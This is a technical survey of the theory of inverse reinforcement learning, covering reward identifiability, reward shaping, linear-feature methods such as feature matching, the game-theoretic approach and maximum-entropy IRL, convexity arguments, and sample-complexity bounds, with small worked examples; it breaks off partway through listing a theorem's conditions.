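# Theoretical limits of inverse reinforcement learning: linear assumptions, data and computation

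## The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour, and how its cost is counted

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from a record of an agent's behaviour, the reward that the agent is pursuing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is given, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The inverse problem arises when people can show what they want more easily than they can write it down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where it is hard to specify exactly how a driver should trade one aim against another.

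Researchers studied this problem before it was called inverse reinforcement learning. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) recounts that Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost from an optimal controller, and that economists took up similar questions in the 1970s. In machine learning, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the rewards that fit a given policy and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. Meanwhile, economists built "dynamic discrete choice" models to infer, for example, a worker's preferences from the jobs they accept.

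Demonstrations take an expert's time, exploring an environment takes time, and planning takes computation. Much of the theory is therefore about how much demonstration, exploration and computation a learner needs, and many of the strongest results rely on the assumption that some part of the problem is linear in known features.

### The environment and the expert

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Some papers instead use no discount and end the process after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state.

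The value V(s) of a policy is the expected total discounted reward from state s onwards. Its Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Write PV(s, a) for the average of V over the next state. The Bellman equation then links the two functions:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ PV(s, a).

Theorems about IRL also need a model of how the expert turns a reward into behaviour, and two models dominate. An exactly optimal expert always takes an action with the highest Q, so that V(s) = max Q(s, a) over the actions. A soft-optimal expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness (entropy). With the bonus at weight 1, this expert's value and policy are

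V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions, and π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The probability of an action is thus proportional to exp(Q), so the agent chooses better actions more often but chooses every action sometimes. In the economists' model, the agent maximises exactly, but a private random shock, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, changes the appeal of each action at each step. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that this model gives the same equations, so records of states and actions cannot be used to distinguish the two models.

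The soft model is popular partly because it makes behaviour more informative. An exactly optimal expert typically uses one action per state, so its behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. For a soft-optimal expert, the difference between the log-probabilities of two actions equals the difference between their Q-values. Action frequencies therefore measure how strongly the expert prefers one action to another, at least within a state.

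### Two goals

The learner in IRL receives expert demonstrations, which are sequences of states and actions produced by the expert's policy. It may also know the transition probabilities or be able to sample from them, but it never observes the rewards.

The criterion for success depends on the purpose. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted both to model how people and animals learn and to give an artificial agent a reward from which it can learn to act well. If the goal is only to act like the expert in the same environment, the learner has to match the expert's behaviour, and behavioural cloning, which predicts actions from states without inferring a reward, may be enough. The learner has to recover the reward if the goal is to find out what the expert values or how the expert would act if the environment changed.

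Theorems use different measures of error for reproducing the expert's behaviour and for recovering the reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) measures the error in behaviour as a statistical distance between the trajectories that the expert generates and those that the learned policy generates. It measures the error in the reward as a weighted squared distance between the true and estimated parameters. The weighting ignores any direction in which changing the reward leaves behaviour unchanged, so even this measure assesses the reward only as far as behaviour can reveal it.

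### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

The simplest ambiguity is that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) point out in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* that this reward is therefore consistent with any exactly optimal expert. This is one reason some methods look for the feasible reward set, meaning all the rewards under which the expert is optimal. The soft model avoids this particular ambiguity, because a soft-optimal agent with zero reward would choose all actions equally often.

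Neither model escapes reward shaping. Take any function c that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + c(s) − γ Pc(s, a).

The reward r′ = r + c − γPc adds c at the agent's current state and subtracts the discounted c of the next state. Along any path these terms cancel except for c at the starting state, which no action can affect. The Bellman equation gives the same result. Suppose Q′ = Q + c. Adding c(s) to every action's Q in a state adds c(s) to V(s), whether V is a maximum or the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Then r′ + γPV′ = r + c − γPc + γPV + γPc = Q + c, so Q′ is the Q-function for r′. Within each state, every action's Q changes by the same amount, so the actions' ranking and soft-optimal probabilities stay the same.

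Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, introduced this family of changes. They also showed that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change is sure to preserve the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the MDP. (Some papers write shaping with the opposite sign, which amounts to replacing c with −c.)

For example, suppose a machine has two states, A and B. The agent can wait, which keeps the state the same, or press a button, which switches it. The discount factor is 0.9. Under the reward r, the agent earns 1 for each step that begins in B and 0 for each step that begins in A. We set c(A) = 0 and c(B) = −1. The table gives the original and shaped rewards, and the Q-values of an exactly optimal agent under each.

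| State and action | Next state | r | r′ | Q under r | Q under r′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wait | A | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| A, press | B | 0 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| B, wait | B | 1 | 0.9 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| B, press | A | 1 | 0 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

The first reward is for being in B, and the second is for choosing the action that leads to B. Under both, the better action in each state has a value 0.9 higher than the other. An exactly optimal agent presses in A and waits in B. A soft-optimal agent takes those actions about 71% of the time, since e^0.9 / (1 + e^0.9) ≈ 0.71. Because each agent behaves the same way under both rewards, no number of demonstrations from this machine can distinguish them.

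Cao and colleagues describe all the rewards that fit a soft-optimal expert whose policy the learner knows exactly. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward produces the observed policy and has v as its value function. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, and the policy places n(k − 1) independent constraints on them, leaving n degrees of freedom. In the two-state machine, the policy places two constraints on four numbers, which leaves two degrees of freedom.

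Setting v to zero gives one member of the family, the logarithm of the policy itself. In the example, that reward is about −0.34 for the action leading to B and −1.24 for the other. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from the observation that a learner who clones the expert and takes logarithms already has a reward that fits perfectly. A good fit to behaviour is therefore no evidence that a method has found the expert's actual reward.

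An exactly optimal expert reveals even less about the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that such an expert fixes the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal, so the gaps between good and bad actions can vary almost freely. In the example, multiplying r by five does not change what the exactly optimal agent does, but it raises the soft-optimal agent's 71% to 99%. Even with a soft-optimal expert, the learner has to know how strongly the expert favours randomness, because a larger reward with proportionally more noise gives the same choices, as the review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes. The review adds that adding a constant to every reward does not affect behaviour only if the agent cannot change the length of the episode. Otherwise, a bonus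 per step gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode.

To judge whether this ambiguity matters, Skalse and colleagues suggest asking whether all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same answer in the intended use. In the original environment, they often do. Shaping changes the value of every policy at state s by the same amount, c(s), so any reward in the soft-optimal expert's family, including the log-policy, ranks policies correctly.

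Although r and r′ were indistinguishable on the original machine, they can lead to different behaviour when the machine changes. Suppose someone rewires it so that pressing always leads to B and waiting always leads to A. An exactly optimal agent with reward r now presses at every step and, starting from B, collects a total of 10. An agent with reward r′ still earns 0.9 for waiting in B, so it waits, falls back to A, presses to return to B, and repeats the cycle. Its total from B, measured by r, is only about 5.3, a loss of almost half.

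### What would narrow the choice

Researchers have tried two remedies, which are to assume more about the reward and to watch the expert in more than one setting.

The simplest assumption is a normalisation, such as fixing in advance the reward of one reference action in each state. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead selects a least-squares reward from those that fit, which at least gives the estimator a clear target. Both methods pick out one reward, but it is the expert's own only if the added condition holds for the expert's reward.

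Restricting the reward to known features can have the same effect. If the reward in the two-state machine must be a multiple of "being in B", shaping cannot produce another allowed reward, and soft-optimal behaviour determines the multiple exactly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the general condition for rewards that are linear in features, which is easier to meet with fewer features. But if the expert's real reward is r′, which rewards heading towards B, the restricted learner will fit the behaviour perfectly with the multiple 1 and wrongly conclude that the reward is r. The data will not reveal the error.

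Watching the same expert in a second environment avoids that kind of guess. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or two discount factors, determine a soft-optimal expert's reward up to an added constant if they differ enough. To check whether they do, Rolland and colleagues test whether a matrix built from the two sets of transition probabilities and discount factors has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. The original and rewired machines meet this condition, with a matrix of rank 3. The expert's behaviour on the rewired machine distinguishes the two rewards, because a soft-optimal expert there presses in B about 71% of the time under r and about 29% under r′.

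Rolland and colleagues also show that observing experts in more environments does not always help. If part of the state evolves independently of the actions and the rest of the state, the reward cannot be determined from any number of experts. This situation is not rare, and typical examples are weather and stock prices.

These results assume that the learner knows the expert's policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows why this assumption matters with a two-state example, where the true reward is again 1 in one state and 0 in the other. In the first environment, the actions have no effect. In the second, one action shifts one transition probability by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero, but when β is small, the negative of the true reward explains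 both experts almost perfectly, so a learner with finite data might well choose it. In a third environment, where actions have a strong effect, the policy produced by this negated reward falls about 4.81 short of the best achievable value. The paper replaces the yes-or-no rank condition with principal angles, which measure how much two environments differ in the reward changes that each leaves undetected.

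*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that chooses, in each round, the environment in which the expert demonstrates next, since some environments may reveal more about the reward than others. The method first cycles through all the environments, then picks the one where behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left most uncertain. The theorem assumes a reward linear in known features and a soft-optimal expert with a known level of randomness. After n rounds, the worst shortfall across the environments is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. The bound on the length of the initial cycling phase does grow with that number, but a much shorter phase was enough in the paper's experiments, where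 the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

### Three things called linear

"Linear" in this literature can describe three objects, and a theorem about one need not imply anything about the others. All three are defined using a feature map φ, a known function that turns each state-action pair into a vector of d numbers.

- A linear reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), with unknown weights θ. The features may be terms that a designer wrote by hand or the output of a pretrained model.
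- Linear dynamics means that P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′), where μ(s′) is an unknown vector for each possible next state. An MDP with both linear dynamics and a linear reward is called a linear MDP.
- A linear value function means that Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) for some weights w.

In a linear MDP the third property follows from the other two. Substituting them into the Bellman equation turns the right-hand side into φ(s, a) · (θ + γ Σ μ(s′)V(s′)), which is linear in φ for any V. A linear reward alone does not guarantee linear Q-values. In the two-state machine, if the only feature equals 1 in B and 0 in A, the reward r is linear in it with weight 1, but the Q-values are not, because any multiple of the feature is zero in A, where Q is 8.1 or 9. The Q-values can also be linear when the reward is not, as happens if the only feature is the Q-function itself.

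A linear reward therefore reduces the number of unknowns the learner must estimate from the expert, but it does not make planning easier in an environment with millions of states. Assumptions about the dynamics or the value function address that difficulty, and they are much stronger claims about the world. Any finite MDP is linear in all three senses if every state-action pair has its own feature, so linearity is a meaningful restriction only when the number of features, d, is small.

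### What the theorems count

Sample complexity is the amount of data a method needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. IRL has two kinds of data to count.

Expert demonstrations are usually harder to obtain than other data, since a skilled person may have to produce each one. The amount of demonstration data is measured in whole trajectories in some theorems and in single state-action pairs in others. If each trajectory has 100 steps, the second figure is 100 times the first for the same data.

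Environment samples show how the world responds to actions, and their usefulness depends on how the learner gets them. Zhao and colleagues distinguish three settings. With a simulator, the learner can sample the outcome of any action in any state. In the online setting, it has to act its way to a state before it can try actions there, so a state that turns up once in a thousand episodes takes about a thousand episodes per visit. In the offline setting, it has only a fixed log, and success depends on coverage, meaning whether the log includes the states and actions that affect the answer.

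Computational complexity is the number of computing steps an algorithm takes, as distinct from the amount of data it needs. Many IRL algorithms contain a nested loop. Each time they revise the reward, they solve a full planning problem to find the behaviour the new reward implies. A theorem can leave out this computation by assuming an oracle, a subroutine that solves the planning problem without adding to the step count.

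Four of the results above show how much the accounts differ.

| Work | What the bound counts | What it leaves out or takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Villin and colleagues, 2026 | Expert trajectories, over several environments | A linear reward, and the means to compute optimal values in each environment |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026 | Expert trajectories, in one environment | A linear reward and access to the MDP |
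| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024 | Steps of the algorithm: of order K²/ε² for K experts and accuracy ε | The cost of planning within each step, left to an oracle |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 (offline) | Episodes in a fixed log, polynomial in the size of the MDP | Finitely many states, and a log with adequate coverage |

The middle column alone is not enough to rank the methods. Suppose one method needs 100 demonstrations and a million simulator steps, while another needs 1,000 demonstrations and no simulator. The first is better for a robotics laboratory with a good simulator and a costly operator, and the second for a hospital that has years of treatment records and no safe way to experiment. One method ranks above another for every user only if it is at least as good on every count, under the same assumptions and for the same goal.

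Two bounds that both count demonstrations may measure error differently. The 2026 theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gives a rate of 1/n, for n trajectories, for both the gap in behaviour and the squared error in the reward parameters. Halving the bound on the behaviour gap therefore takes twice as many trajectories, while halving the bound on the unsquared parameter error takes four times as many.

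## How a linear reward makes the search a convex problem

When the reward is linear, the total reward along any path is the weight vector θ times the total of the features φ along it, and the same holds for averages over paths. Write f(π) for the feature totals of a policy π, meaning the d numbers

f(π) = E[φ(s₀, a₀) + γφ(s₁, a₁) + γ²φ(s₂, a₂) + …],

where the average runs over the paths that π generates from the start. The value of π at the start is θ · f(π). A policy may be a table with millions of entries, but two policies with the same d feature totals have the same value under every reward in the class.

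The learner can therefore do as well as the expert without knowing θ. It estimates the expert's feature totals, f_E, by averaging over the demonstrations, then looks for a policy with the same totals. An approximate match is enough, because the policy's value differs from the expert's by at most the length of θ times the distance between the two vectors of totals.

If an agent tosses a coin at the start to choose between two policies and follows the chosen one throughout, its feature totals are the average of the two policies' totals, weighted by the coin's odds. The totals that policies and mixtures can achieve therefore form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. This helps in practice because any local minimum of a convex (bowl-shaped) function over a convex set is also a global minimum.

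### A linear programme for a known policy

The earliest method works directly with values. The first algorithm in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* takes as input the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the expert's action in every state. It treats each state's reward as a separate unknown, which is equivalent to giving every state its own feature.

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, set out the calculation in matrix form. Let P_E be the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's actions, and P_a the matrix for an agent that takes action a everywhere. Since V = r + γP_E V, the expert's values are V = (I − γP_E)⁻¹r, which is linear in r. The expert is optimal if its action leads, on average, to at least as good a next state as any other action does:

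(P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a.

These are linear inequalities in r, so the rewards that satisfy them form a convex set. The set includes every constant reward, including zero, so the programme needs a rule for choosing among them. It maximises the sum over states of the margin by which the expert's action beats the next best, minus λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, and keeps every reward between −R and R. The output is one reward per state. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, classes this as inverse optimisation, the search for an objective that makes an observed decision optimal.

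In the two-state machine of the previous section, the expert always moves to B, so the inequalities reduce to r(B) ≥ r(A). The programme maximises 2(r(B) − r(A)) − λ(|r(A)| + |r(B)|). If λ is below 2, it returns R for B and −R for A, which is the true reward up to scale and an added constant. If λ is above 2, it returns zero for both states. Zhu and colleagues prove that every problem has such a threshold and recommend a λ just below it, which tends to give the simplest nonzero reward.

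They also rewrite the programme so that CVXPY, a general-purpose package for convex optimisation, can solve it. Solving it for a 16 × 16 grid with five actions took 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, and its optimal policy agreed with the expert's in 94% of states. Since the constraints keep every expert action optimal, the policies probably differ in the other 6% because several actions are equally good there.

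That grid already produces 2,560 inequalities, and the number grows with the number of states. Ng and Russell's second algorithm, for large state spaces, makes the reward a linear function of chosen features. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the algorithm imposes the inequalities only at sampled states and penalises violations rather than forbidding them, in case no reward of this form makes the expert exactly optimal.

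### Feature matching, worked on a small grid

Abbeel and Ng dropped the requirement to know the expert's whole policy. Their algorithm takes n demonstrated trajectories, a feature map, the environment without its reward, and a planner that finds the best policy for any reward. The algorithm repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, then adds the best policy for those weights to those policies.

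A robot starts in the bottom-left cell of a grid with two rows and three columns. The bottom-right cell holds a charging dock, and the cell between these two is muddy. At each of six steps, the robot moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. One feature counts the steps that end on the dock, and the other counts the steps that end in mud. There is no discount. The expert's true weights are 1 for the dock and −3 for mud. The table gives the totals for three policies.

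| Policy | Dock | Mud | Reward with weights (1, 0) | Reward with weights (1, −3) | Reward with weights (1, −5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go straight through the mud to the dock | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Go round by the top row to the dock | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The expert goes round, so f_E = (3, 0). Suppose the algorithm's first policy is to stay at the start. The expert differs from that policy only in its dock steps, so the algorithm first guesses the weights (1, 0), and the planner returns the straight route.

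The matching step then finds the mixture of the two known policies whose totals are nearest to the expert's. This mixture takes the straight route with probability 15/26, or about 0.58, and otherwise stays put. Its totals are (2.88, 0.58), which is 0.59 away from the expert's. The new weights point from the mixture's totals towards the expert's, in the direction (0.12, −0.58), which is proportional to (1, −5). With these weights, the planner goes around by the top row, and the algorithm stops because the totals now match the expert's exactly.

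If the algorithm had stopped one step earlier, its mixture of two policies would have come within 0.59 of the expert's value for any weights of length 1, although neither policy resembles what the expert does. In general, the algorithm stops once the distance is at most ε. Abbeel and Ng prove that this takes on the order of d/((1 − γ)²ε²) iterations, times a logarithmic factor. The algorithm outputs the collection of policies, from which a person can pick one or the algorithm can form the nearest mixture.

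Their second theorem concerns demonstrations. It assumes that each feature lies between 0 and 1, that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, and that the planner is exact. The expert need not be optimal. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's value falls at most ε below the expert's if

n ≥ 2d/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2d/δ).

The proof bounds the error in each feature's average with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of bounded quantities strays from its mean. With enough trajectories, all d errors are below ε/(2√d), so the estimated totals are within ε/2 of the true ones. The matching procedure accounts for the other ε/2 of the allowed error.

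The bound does not depend on the number of states, but with ten features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible total) and δ = 0.05, it requires about 12,000 trajectories. Abbeel and Ng's experiments needed far fewer. In a driving simulator with 15 features, one two-minute demonstration per style was enough to reproduce each of five driving styles, at least as judged by eye.

### A game against the least favourable weights

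A learner that matches the expert also copies the expert's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) replaced matching with a game. The learner chooses a mixture of policies, an opponent chooses the reward weights, and the learner's score is how much more reward it earns than the expert under those weights. The input is the same as before, except that the user must also know whether each feature raises or lowers the reward, so that the weights can be non-negative and sum to 1.

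The learner's guaranteed score v* cannot be negative, because for any fixed weights the best policy is at least as good as the expert, and by von Neumann's minimax theorem the order in which the two players move does not change the result. The score is positive when some mixture of policies does better than the expert on every feature. Suppose the expert is a clumsy robot that lingers in the mud, with totals of 4 dock steps and 2 mud steps. A learner that matches features will reproduce the delay. The straight route has one more dock step and one fewer mud step, so it beats the robot by 1 whatever the weights, and a learner playing the game will take it.

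To solve the game, the algorithm starts with equal weights, and the planner finds a policy for the resulting reward. The algorithm then shifts weight towards the features on which the learner does worst relative to the expert, and repeats. It outputs an even mixture of all the policies found, whose value is at least the expert's plus v* minus ε. The number of rounds grows with log d, compared with d log d in Abbeel and Ng's bound.

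The bound on the number of demonstrations also no longer has a factor of d, although its constant is larger. Syed and Schapire note that allowing weights of either sign roughly doubles the number of features. Their theorem then also requires about 12,000 trajectories in the ten-feature example, assuming no planning error and no estimation error beyond that from sampling demonstrations. With 1,000 features it requires about 20,000, compared with 2.1 million under the 2004 bound. Syed and Schapire attribute the improvement to a better analysis, which they believe also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

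### Choosing among the policies that match

Many policies and mixtures can have the same feature totals. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose the most random distribution over paths that matches the expert's totals. When actions have predictable results, this distribution gives a path with feature totals f a probability proportional to exp(θ · f). Paths with equal reward are therefore equally likely, and paths with higher reward are exponentially more likely.

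Finding this distribution is the same as choosing the θ that makes the demonstrated paths most probable. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the expert's average feature totals minus the model's, so the search raises the weight of any feature the model's paths have too little of. The method takes known dynamics, features and demonstrations, and returns a weight vector and a single stochastic policy.

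Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a road network with over 300,000 segments and 22 features. On held-out trips, the most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, and an earlier margin-based method gave 75.3%.

When transitions are random, the 2008 model is only an approximation, which assumes that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed the approximation. They maximise the uncertainty of each action given only what the agent has seen so far, so that no action can depend on future random outcomes. The solution is the soft-optimal policy of the previous section, with the reward θ · φ. They also prove that this policy has the smallest worst-case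 log loss among predictors based only on the expert's feature totals and the dynamics. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this approach the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

The theorem requires that at least one policy that gives every action a nonzero probability can match the expert's totals. The robot that always goes round the mud fails this condition, because any policy that sometimes enters the mud or dawdles has different totals. Fitting the model to this robot drives the weights towards infinity. To avoid this, Ziebart and colleagues suggest letting the totals differ by a small amount, and later work often bounds the length of the weight vector θ.

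### Why the loss is convex

Abbeel and Ng's method, the game and the entropy methods can all be written with one loss function. Let H(π) be the expected total entropy of a policy's actions, and let

J*(θ) = max over π of [θ · f(π) + H(π)]

be the best achievable value with weights θ. Min-max IRL minimises

L(θ) = J*(θ) − θ · f_E,

which, apart from a constant for the expert's own entropy, is how far the expert falls short of the best policy. Without the entropy term, and with non-negative weights that sum to 1, this is Syed and Schapire's game with the opponent moving first. Abbeel and Ng's choice of weights minimises the same quantity over weights of length at most 1, with the maximum taken only over the policies found so far.

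To see that L is convex, hold one policy fixed. The expression θ · f(π) + H(π) is then a linear function of θ plus a constant. Take two weight vectors θ₁ and θ₂, let θ̄ be their midpoint, and let π̄ be the best policy for θ̄. Then

J*(θ̄) = ½[θ₁ · f(π̄) + H(π̄)] + ½[θ₂ · f(π̄) + H(π̄)] ≤ ½J*(θ₁) + ½J*(θ₂),

because π̄ can do no better than the best policy for θ₁ or the best policy for θ₂. The same argument works at any other point between them, so J* is convex. Subtracting the linear term θ · f_E leaves the curvature unchanged, so L is convex too.

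The gradient of L at θ is f(π_θ) − f_E, where π_θ is the soft-optimal policy for θ. At a minimum in the interior of the allowed weights, the gradient is zero, so the learned policy matches the expert's features. Because L is convex, gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Each evaluation of J* still requires solving a planning problem, so the search may take a lot of computation.

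This argument does not carry over fully to maximum-likelihood IRL. For a soft-optimal policy, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). In an undiscounted problem with a fixed start s₁, applying the Bellman equation at each step gives, for one demonstrated path,

−log-likelihood = V(s₁) − (total reward on the path) + Σ [V(sₜ₊₁) − PV(sₜ, aₜ)].

The first two terms are the min-max loss for that path. The sum measures how much better each next state turned out than the average. It vanishes when transitions are deterministic and averages to zero over unlimited data, so the two methods are equivalent in those cases, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find in their 2026 paper. With random transitions and finite data, the sum subtracts PV, which is convex in θ, so the result is generally not convex.

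The derivation requires the reward to be linear in its parameters. Min-max IRL is always convex in the reward when the reward is treated as a list of values, one for each state-action pair. But if a neural network with weights θ produces those values, a fixed policy's value is no longer linear in θ, and the inequality above fails.

### Rewards that the features cannot express

Feature matching's guarantees cover only rewards that the features can express. Suppose the robot's features count dock steps but omit mud. A learner can match the expert's 3 dock steps exactly by taking the straight route 60% of the time and staying at the start otherwise. Under the expert's true weights, this mixture earns 3 − 3 × 0.6 = 1.2, while the expert earns 3.

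Abbeel and Ng describe the loss as graceful because it is at most proportional to the largest error in the best linear approximation of the reward. In Syed and Schapire's setting, if the approximation is off by up to ε_R in any state, the bound on the shortfall rises by 2ε_R/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 adds 2 to the bound, on a scale where the largest possible total is 100. The increase is small only if the approximation is very close, and the demonstrations' feature totals don't show when it is poor.

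Even with complete features, the learner may not recover the reward. On the grid, the algorithm stopped at weights proportional to (1, −5), although the true weights were (1, −3), because going round is optimal whenever the penalty for a step in mud is more than twice the reward for a step on the dock. The difference matters if the grid changes. With a third row added and the cell above the mud blocked, going round takes all six steps, only one of them on the dock. The straight route is then better under the true weights, by 2 to 1, but an agent with the learned weights still goes round. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, although those from the driving experiment mostly made sense. Collisions, for instance, had a negative weight for the careful driver and a positive one for the driver who tried to hit other cars.

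### When zero is the only linear reward

With dock steps as the only feature, the expert, who takes 3 of them, is optimal only if the reward is zero. A positive weight makes the straight route optimal, with 5 dock steps, and a negative weight makes it optimal to stay at the start, with none.

The same thing can happen with two features and a single decision. Suppose an expert has four actions, with features (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1), and chooses the last. The point (1, 1) lies inside the triangle formed by the other three and equals half of the first plus a quarter of each of the others. Under any linear reward function, its reward is therefore the same weighted average of theirs. The expert's action can be optimal only if all four rewards are equal, and since the reward at (0, 0) is always zero, θ must be zero. If the expert's action were instead at (3, 3), outside the triangle,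 θ = (1, 1) would make it optimal, with a reward of 6 against at most 4 for the others.

Choosing (1, 1) is rational for someone who wants a balance and whose reward is the smaller of the two features, since every alternative then earns zero. A soft-optimal model avoids the collapse to zero here but explains the choice hardly any better. Its best-fitting weights, about −0.17 for each feature, reproduce the average features (1, 1) exactly, but the resulting policy picks the expert's action only 26% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice among the four actions.

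Proposition 3.1 in *How to Scale Inverse RL to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) gives a general result for problems with a fixed horizon. At each time step, it compares the features of the expert's actions in the states the expert can reach with the features of the other actions in those states. If no hyperplane (in two dimensions, a line) separates the two sets of features at any time step, then zero is the only linear reward under which the expert is optimal.

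The proposition needs a qualification when the expert can reach several states at the same time step, because it pools the features of all those states, while optimality depends only on comparisons between actions in the same state. Suppose there is a single feature, and its value is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the alternative in one state, and 3 and 2 in another. No threshold separates 1 and 3 from 0 and 2, but the weight θ = 1 makes the expert optimal in both states. A safer test subtracts each alternative's features from those of the expert's action in the same state, and checks whether any non-zero weights make the weighted sum of each difference's features non-negative. In a linear MDP the Q-values are linear in the features, so if no time step has such weights, the Q-values must all be zero, and so must the reward.

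The linear programme can also return zero because the expert's goal changes over time. Zhu and colleagues point out that animals in behavioural experiments often pursue a series of subgoals, so their actions conflict when treated as a single policy, which makes a result of zero likely. To avoid this, they split the record where the goal changes and fit a separate reward to each part, imposing the inequalities only at the states visited in that part.

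If the features are the problem, the solution is to add more. In the example with four actions, a third feature equal to the smaller of the first two makes the expert's reward linear again. With a separate feature for every state-action pair, many nonzero rewards fit any deterministic expert, as Lazzati and colleagues note, but this makes d very large in all the bounds above.

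## How many demonstrations a linear reward needs

Under Abbeel and Ng's bound, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n demonstrated trajectories, so halving the permitted error takes four times as many demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note in their May 2026 paper that later bounds on the min-max loss have the same rate and grow with the square of the horizon. Their 2024 result on recovering the reward weights also required the expert to visit every state with at least some minimum probability (uniform state coverage).

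The 2026 paper improves on both results with its 1/n rates for the squared error in the weights and the error in behaviour. These rates hold for min-max IRL with an entropy bonus and a linear reward, without a coverage assumption.

### Why the error can shrink as 1/n

For example, a robot might make one decision per demonstration, whether to recharge. The only feature is 1 if it recharges and 0 if not, and the robot is soft-optimal with an entropy bonus of weight 1. If the true weight θ is 0, the robot recharges half the time, but in 100 demonstrations it might well recharge 55 times. Min-max IRL would then choose a weight of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, because the policy for that weight recharges 55% of the time.

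Let L(θ) be the min-max loss for a learner who knows the expert's average feature totals exactly. Let Δ be the error in the totals that the actual learner computes from the demonstrations, here 0.05. The actual learner minimises L(θ) − θ · Δ. The older style of proof bounds the resulting excess loss by the most that θ · Δ can vary over the allowed range of weights. If θ ranges from −5 to 5, the loss at the estimate exceeds the minimum by at most 2 × 5 × 0.05 = 0.5. With n demonstrations, this bound shrinks only as fast as Δ does, in proportion to 1/√n.

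A sharper bound uses the fact that the estimate θ̂ minimises the tilted loss. If θ* is the minimiser of L, then

L(θ̂) − L(θ*) ≤ (θ̂ − θ*) · Δ.

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, and the true excess is 0.005. Both factors shrink as 1/√n, so their product shrinks as 1/n.

The first factor shrinks only because L is curved. The second derivative of L is 0.25 at θ = 0, so a tilt of 0.05 moves the minimum by about 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. If L were flat, the same tilt would move the estimate to the edge of the allowed range.

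### The theorem and its conditions

The main theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (their Theorem 4.4) covers MDPs with a fixed horizon T, whose states and actions may be continuous. The entropy bonus has a known weight β > 0, so the soft-optimal policy is proportional to exp(Q/β). There are three conditions:

- The reward is linear in known features. The weights are bounded, and the feature totals from any step to the end of the episode have length at most B.
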